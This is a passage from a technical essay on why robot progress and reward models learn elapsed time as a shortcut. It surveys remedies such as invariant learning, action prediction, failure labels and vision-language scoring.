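A progress model trained on temporal distance has to predict time, while the adversary would train it to make time unpredictable. These goals conflict, so the labels would have to come from another source, such as people who judge the task state. Even then, a strong adversary would also try to remove information about dungeon level, since deeper levels usually come later.

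*Domain-Invariant Per-Frame Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Imitation Learning with Visual Observations* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses an adversary to remove differences in appearance between the expert's body and the learner's, so that one kind of robot can learn from another. Part of the reward model is deliberately trained on labels that depend on time. An expert frame at step $t$ of a recording with $H$ steps gets the label $(t/H + 1)/2$, so a frame from the middle gets 0.75, and frames from anyone else get 0. If a timer looked the same in both robots' videos, the adversary would not remove it, and the reward model could read the expert's labels directly from it.

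*UR-VC* (2026) corrects the time labels using similar frames from other recordings of the same task, and leaves the images unchanged. In 150 recordings of a robot flattening and folding, 98% of frames had a close match in another recording. If one robot takes twice as long as another to reach the same fold, a timer shows different readings for the matching frames, so the timer can no longer predict the corrected labels perfectly.

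## What must be known when no feature list is given

Correcting time labels with matching frames from other recordings helps only if some robots reach the same point in the task sooner than others. If every demonstration runs at the same steady pace, matching frames show the same timer reading, and the timer still predicts the corrected labels. No training method can determine from such recordings alone whether a model should follow the timer or the task. That evidence must come from another source, such as recordings from different settings, the robot's actions, labelled failures or the general knowledge of a large pre-trained model. With any of these, the designer doesn't need a list of shortcut features, but does need other knowledge about the task.

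### A choice the recordings can't settle

Let $s$ be the share of a task that is complete, and let $c = t/T$ be the elapsed time divided by the usual length of a demonstration. At a steady pace, $s$ also equals $t/T$, so models that output $c$, $s$ or their average all fit every demonstration perfectly. They disagree once a robot stalls and has done only 30% of the task after 60% of the usual time:

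| Model | Halfway through a steady demonstration | After the stall |
|---|---:|---:|
| $c$ | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| $s$ | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| $(c+s)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.45 |

A person looking at the stalled robot would label the frame 0.3, which only the second model predicts. A label computed from elapsed time would be 0.6, so the same recording would support the wrong model. Without a label, the frame shows that the models disagree but not which one to keep. The recordings therefore need to include moments when elapsed time doesn't match task progress, and the labels at those moments have to reflect task progress.

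One labelled stall still doesn't rule out every wrong model. A model that outputs the smaller of $c$ and $s$ also gives 0.3 here. But when an unusually fast robot completes 80% of the task in half the usual time, this model outputs 0.5 instead of 0.8. Ruling it out requires recordings of fast work as well as stalls.

### What the impossibility results cover

Bruce and colleagues hoped that unsupervised methods could separate timing information from everything else. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that such separation is impossible in general without further assumptions. They studied disentangled representations, in which each factor behind a picture, such as the daylight or the position of a cup, has its own coordinate.

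The simplest case has two independent factors, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each with a standard normal distribution. Now define

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

The factors $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and normally distributed, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ can be computed from them. A world driven by the $u$ factors could therefore produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. A method given only the pictures can't distinguish the two worlds, and if it separates the $z$ factors, it mixes the $u$ factors. Locatello and colleagues proved that such an alternative exists for any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, normal or not.

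*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with infinite data, though structure in real data may happen to lead a model to the right factors. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and training settings mattered more than the method, and they found no reliable way to identify good models without labels for the true factors.

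The theorem doesn't fully settle the question for progress models, because it assumes independent factors, whereas time and task state rise together in demonstrations. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent factors but didn't prove one. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that also use the order of the frames or the agent's actions. Even if a method separated the factors perfectly, someone would still have to choose which to discard. NetHack's turn counter and dungeon level, for example, both tend to rise during a game, so putting them in different coordinates wouldn't show which one to remove.

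Labels don't necessarily solve this problem. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with pictures of the digits 0 and 1 in red or green. The shape matches the label in 75% of the pictures and the colour matches it in 85%. The shape may determine the label, with some noise, while the colour tends to go along with the label, or the roles may be reversed. Both processes produce exactly the same data. For instance, shape and colour both match the label in $0.75 \times 0.85 = 63.75\%$ of pictures either way.

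Lin and colleagues built both datasets and tested models on new pictures in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time:

| Training method | Test accuracy when shape determines the label | Test accuracy when colour determines the label |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which guesses how to divide the data into groups | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, which receives the true groups | 66.4% | 84.7% |
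| Ordinary training on the correct feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL has a built-in bias that happened to suit the first dataset, so results from that dataset alone would have suggested that it could find shortcuts by itself.

Lin and colleagues also proved more generally that whenever the shortcut is related to the label, some other process would produce the same data with different correct features. They define correct features as the direct causes of the label. This definition is awkward for a progress model trained on time labels, because elapsed time directly causes those labels, which makes the clock the correct feature and dungeon level the shortcut.

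### Comparing environments

IRM did well on both datasets because it knew which of two environments each picture came from. The two processes look the same in the pooled data but different once the environments are separated:

| What determines the label | Shape matches the label in environments 1 and 2 | Colour matches the label in environments 1 and 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shape | 75%, 75% | 80%, 90% |
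| Colour | 80%, 70% | 85%, 85% |

The correct feature is the one whose relationship with the label stays the same. IRM (invariant risk minimization), a method from 2019, looks for a representation on which one predictor works best in every environment. Lin and colleagues measure violations by training an extra predictor for each environment. If $R_k$ is the error in environment $k$, $f$ the shared predictor and $f_k$ the extra one, the penalty is

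$$\sum_k \big[R_k(f) - R_k(f_k)\big]$$

A feature that means different things in different environments raises this penalty, because the extra predictors can adapt to each environment but the shared predictor can't.

Whether this works against a clock depends on the clock and the labels. Suppose robots in two workshops put four cups on a shelf at a steady pace, taking 20 seconds in one workshop and 40 in the other. The table shows whether each clue implies the same label in both:

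| Clue | Label is the share of the recording elapsed | Label is the temporal distance between two frames |
|---|---|---|
| Timer in seconds | No (10 seconds means 0.5 or 0.25) | Yes |
| Position among 16 evenly spaced frames | Yes | No |
| Number of cups on the shelf | Yes | No (one more cup means 5 or 10 seconds) |

With the first kind of label, the penalty would discourage use of the timer, but it wouldn't favour either the cups or the frame's position. With the second kind, which the NetHack model used, only the timer is stable, so the penalty would push the model towards the timer and away from the task.

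Labels based on the task state would avoid that outcome. The environments would still have to differ in timing, for example because robots in one workshop often pause. If the timing is equally regular everywhere, the frame's position predicts the label as consistently as the cups do.

Often nobody has divided the data into environments. ZIN, the method of Lin and colleagues, learns a division from extra information about each example, such as where or when someone took a photograph. It chooses the division that makes the penalty as large as possible, then trains a model to keep the penalty small. Under some technical assumptions, ZIN finds the correct features only if two conditions hold:

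1. Once the correct features are known, the extra information reveals nothing more about the label.
2. For every shortcut, some division based on the extra information changes its relationship with the label.

Time is often useful as extra information. In one test, Lin and colleagues predicted the relative prices of houses built after 1950 from data on older houses. Using the year of construction to form environments reduced the mean squared error from 0.476 to 0.334. But the elapsed time in a robot recording breaks the first condition if it is also the label. The date of the recording or the name of the workshop might be suitable instead.

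ZIN helps less when the information it uses is poorly chosen. In a test of land cover classification from satellite data, ordinary training reached 58.3% accuracy on a new continent, while ZIN reached 62.5% using climate and 66.1% using location. Lin and colleagues attribute climate's smaller gain to its being informative about the land cover itself. In another test, a model had to recognise smiles in photographs where smiling was correlated with gender. Using one extra attribute left accuracy in the worst test group at 47.6%, while using seven raised it to 67.3%.

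So the designer has to know that some grouping changes the shortcut and leaves the task alone, but doesn't have to name the shortcut. The method keeps any shortcut that behaves the same in every group, such as a turn counter that works identically in every game. The guarantees cover only selecting from ready-made features or combining them linearly. Lin and colleagues have no guarantee for a neural network that learns its own features from pixels, and neither does IRM, even when it receives the true environments.

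### Using the agent's actions

A wall clock keeps running no matter what a robot does, whereas a cup on a table usually moves because the robot moved it. If a recording includes the robot's actions, a model can learn this difference without anyone pointing out the clock.

*Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Saran and colleagues, 2024) uses "exogenous noise" for anything in the observation that changes over time independently of the agent's actions and doesn't influence the agent's state. Its examples include geese walking in the background and changes in lighting. A timer also fits the definition, so exogenous noise can be perfectly regular despite its name.

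One way to filter out exogenous variables is to give a network two observations from the same recording and train it to predict the action the agent took after the first one. Let $h$ be the part of the first observation that the agent can affect and $\xi$ the exogenous part, with $h'$ and $\xi'$ for the next observation. If each observation reveals both parts, the probability of action $a$ is

$$P(a \mid h, \xi, h', \xi') = \frac{\pi(a \mid h, \xi)\,P(h' \mid h, a)}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid h, \xi)\,P(h' \mid h, b)}$$

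where $\pi$ is the policy that produced the recording. The chance that the clock moves from $\xi$ to $\xi'$ doesn't appear, because it is the same for every action and cancels out. If the policy also ignores the clock, then $\xi$ drops out completely, and the network has no reason to represent it.

Using observations several steps apart helps. In NetHack, a step to the left looks much the same on dungeon levels 2 and 3, so a network that compares neighbouring screens could ignore the level. But if the screen 20 steps later shows a deeper level, the first action was probably a step towards the stairs. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) gives guarantees for a method based on this idea when the part of the world the agent controls behaves almost deterministically.

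A designer could then freeze the trained network and feed its output to a progress model. Even if it were trained on time labels, the progress model couldn't use the clock, because the clock would no longer be in its input.

Misra and colleagues compared ACRO, a method that predicts actions, with three methods that learn from video alone, in a grid world and two scenarios from a first-person shooter. Two of the video methods worked well without exogenous noise but got worse with it, while ACRO continued to do well. The third, which learns by reconstructing its input, was unpredictable.

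Temporal contrastive learning was especially prone to failure. This method trains a network to judge whether one frame follows another or comes from a different video, which is easy when the frames show a clock. If each video has 100 frames and the frames in each true pair are eight apart, a network that checks only whether the clock has advanced by eight accepts every true pair and wrongly accepts about one false pair in 92. Learning about the game would barely improve its performance.

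However, a network trained to predict actions can also retain the clock. The formula requires a policy that ignores the clock, and demonstrations at a steady pace don't meet that requirement. If the robot always closes its gripper after two seconds, the clock predicts the action. Zhang and An make this point about imitation learning, where training favors any feature that predicts the next action. The same applies to training an action-predicting network. Random actions would remove the connection between clock and action, but a robot acting at random will rarely get far into a long task.

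Random actions can also make the network drop information the task needs. For example, a delivery robot should cross a road only when the light is green. The light changes whatever the robot does, so representing it doesn't help a network trained on random actions. With expert drivers, the light predicts whether the robot moves, so the network keeps it, but if all the drivers work at the same pace, the network may also keep the clock. The best recordings would come from experts who obey the light and work at varying speeds. Misra and colleagues rule out this problem by assuming that the reward depends only on the agent's action and the part of the world that isn't exogenous.

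NetHack's turn counter is a further complication because the agent partly controls it, through menus and repeated waits. Changes in the counter therefore give information about the player's commands, so tracking it would be useful to the network. A robot's battery light poses the same problem if the battery drains faster when the robot moves.

None of this works on recordings without actions, such as the NetHack games. Misra and colleagues prove that learning from video can require exponentially more data than learning from recordings with actions when exogenous noise is present. Their result applies to a compact representation trained on video and then frozen. It describes the worst case, so a particular set of videos may be easier to learn from.

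To avoid needing expert actions, a designer could instead train the network on the agent's own play, where the actions are known, and then use it to process the expert recordings. But a beginner in NetHack rarely leaves the first few levels, so the network might work poorly on the deeper levels in expert games.

Someone who uses action prediction doesn't have to list irrelevant features, but must assume that every feature that matters to the task is one the agent can affect or the demonstrator responds to.

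### Labelling stalls and failures

People can also label the task state directly, including in recordings where something goes wrong. Rewound clips and annotated retries supply some examples of lost progress, but different failures expose different shortcuts. Suppose the robot has worked for 60% of the usual time and completed 30% of the task. The columns show four quantities a model might follow, each as a share of its total in a normal demonstration:

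| What went wrong | Elapsed time | Amount of movement | Objects put down | Task state |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The robot stood still half the time | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| It moved its wrist without effect half the time | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| It put half the objects on the wrong shelf | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Labelled examples of a robot standing still would correct a model that relies on elapsed time, but not one that relies on movement. Examples of useless movement wouldn't correct a model that counts the objects the robot has put down, regardless of where it put them.

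Recordings of real robots contain few examples of some of these failures. In RRM-Bench-1K, the benchmark by Liang and colleagues, wrong placements are much rarer than drops and faulty releases. General-purpose models predicted a fall much more often than usual after a drop, but hardly more often than usual after a wrong placement. Specialised reward models reacted to wrong placements more often, but none detected more than half of them.

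Liang and colleagues collected failed attempts in which the robot's movements looked right but had no effect or broke the instruction. Three of the models, including VLAC-Cut, each gave at least half of these failures a final score as high as that of the median successful attempt at the same task.

Labels based on the task state require a description of the task, like the conditions that Liang and colleagues wrote for each of their tasks. This description lists what matters for the task instead of what to ignore. The instruction contains part of that list, but people have to write a new list for every task.

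A limited camera view can undermine even correct labels. More than a third of the single views in the benchmark show only partial or insufficient evidence for judging the task. If a model trains on a view that hides the shelf, its labels depend on something missing from its input, and elapsed time may be the best predictor left.

A general rule can sometimes replace labels. Zhang and An used one to drop idle frames from a robot's memory. They discarded any stretch that ended with the robot back in an earlier position and the rest of the scene unchanged, if no contact was made or broken in between. When they interrupted the robot with grasps at empty air on SwingXtimes, the task of carrying a cube back and forth, the rule raised successes from 13 to 43 out of 50.

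The rule assumes that nothing important happened if everything is back where it was. That is wrong for repetitive tasks, because a real repetition can also end where it began. On PickXtimes, the rule made the robot succeed less often when nobody interrupted it. The assumption is also wrong for tasks that depend on waiting, such as leaving an object somewhere for a set time.

### Letting a general-purpose model name the events

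A large vision-language model already knows a good deal about cups, shelves and screws, so it may be able to work out from the instruction what counts as progress. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARS*, use such a model to score robot recordings without training it for the purpose. Their system works in three stages:

1. One copy of the model watches the recording and proposes a timeline of events, such as the robot grasping a pot or accidentally switching off a stove. It can zoom in or examine a short stretch more closely.
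2. A second copy, which doesn't receive the first copy's full reasoning, gathers its own evidence and confirms or revises each event. If it changes an event, it has to check it again.
3. The second copy then draws a progress curve from the confirmed events. Failed attempts earn nothing, and setbacks lower the score.

Hu and colleagues first tested whether reward models' scores depend on which object a robot is handling. They made 500 simulated recordings of a robot moving one of two objects, and paired each recording with a correct instruction and with one that named the other object. With the wrong instruction, the score should never rise. ARS, running on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, kept its score from rising 91.8% of the time. Robometer did so 24.0% of the time, although its scores followed the order of the frames almost perfectly when the instruction was correct.

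A model that relied only on elapsed time would get zero on this test, since its progress estimate would rise whatever the instruction. But the test can't rule out all reliance on elapsed time, because the robot makes steady progress in every recording. A model could get full marks by checking whether the robot has the right object and then simply counting frames.

A second experiment is more informative about time. Hu and colleagues took 4,096 simulated attempts at long tasks, nearly half of them failures, and divided them into chunks of ten actions. They kept the chunks during which a model's score rose and trained a robot policy to imitate them:

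| Chunks kept | Share kept | Success of the trained policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 100% | 44.2% |
| Those where Robometer's score rose | 89.5% | 46.8% |
| Those where ARS's score rose | 66.9% | 57.9% |
| Those from attempts labelled successful | 38.5% | 52.6% |
| Those where progress computed from the simulator's state rose | 57.2% | 66.5% |

Elapsed time rises during every chunk, so a model that tracked only elapsed time would keep every chunk and produce the result in the first row. ARS did 13.7 points better, which shows that it supplied useful information about the task. The independent check made a difference, since success was only 51.8% when the same copy of the model both proposed and checked the events.

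ARS doesn't need a list of shortcuts or a description of each task, but it depends on the underlying model's knowledge. With a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, it kept its score from rising under the wrong instruction only 62.5% of the time. The two copies may also make the same mistakes, which a second check won't catch.

People can still help by supplying some of the missing knowledge. In another experiment, a real robot had to fasten three screws on a washing machine. A policy trained on demonstrations alone succeeded in 58.0% of trials, and adding chunks selected by ARS raised this to 72.0%. When Hu and colleagues also gave ARS three pictures of important moments in the task, with short explanations, success reached 81.5%. They trained only one policy for each condition, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

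Elapsed time can also affect the score again in a small way when ARS draws its curve. The model may interpolate progress between two points, which makes the score rise steadily with time. If the robot stalls between those points and neither copy detects it, the robot gets credit for waiting.

ARS is also slow, requiring about 25 model queries for each simulated attempt, and it uses later frames to interpret earlier ones. It is therefore suited to selecting training data but not to rewarding a robot while it works. Hu and colleagues suggest training a faster reward model on ARS's scores. Those scores would reflect task progress better than time labels do, but if the recordings contained few stalls or setbacks, the faster model could fit the scores by learning to track elapsed time.
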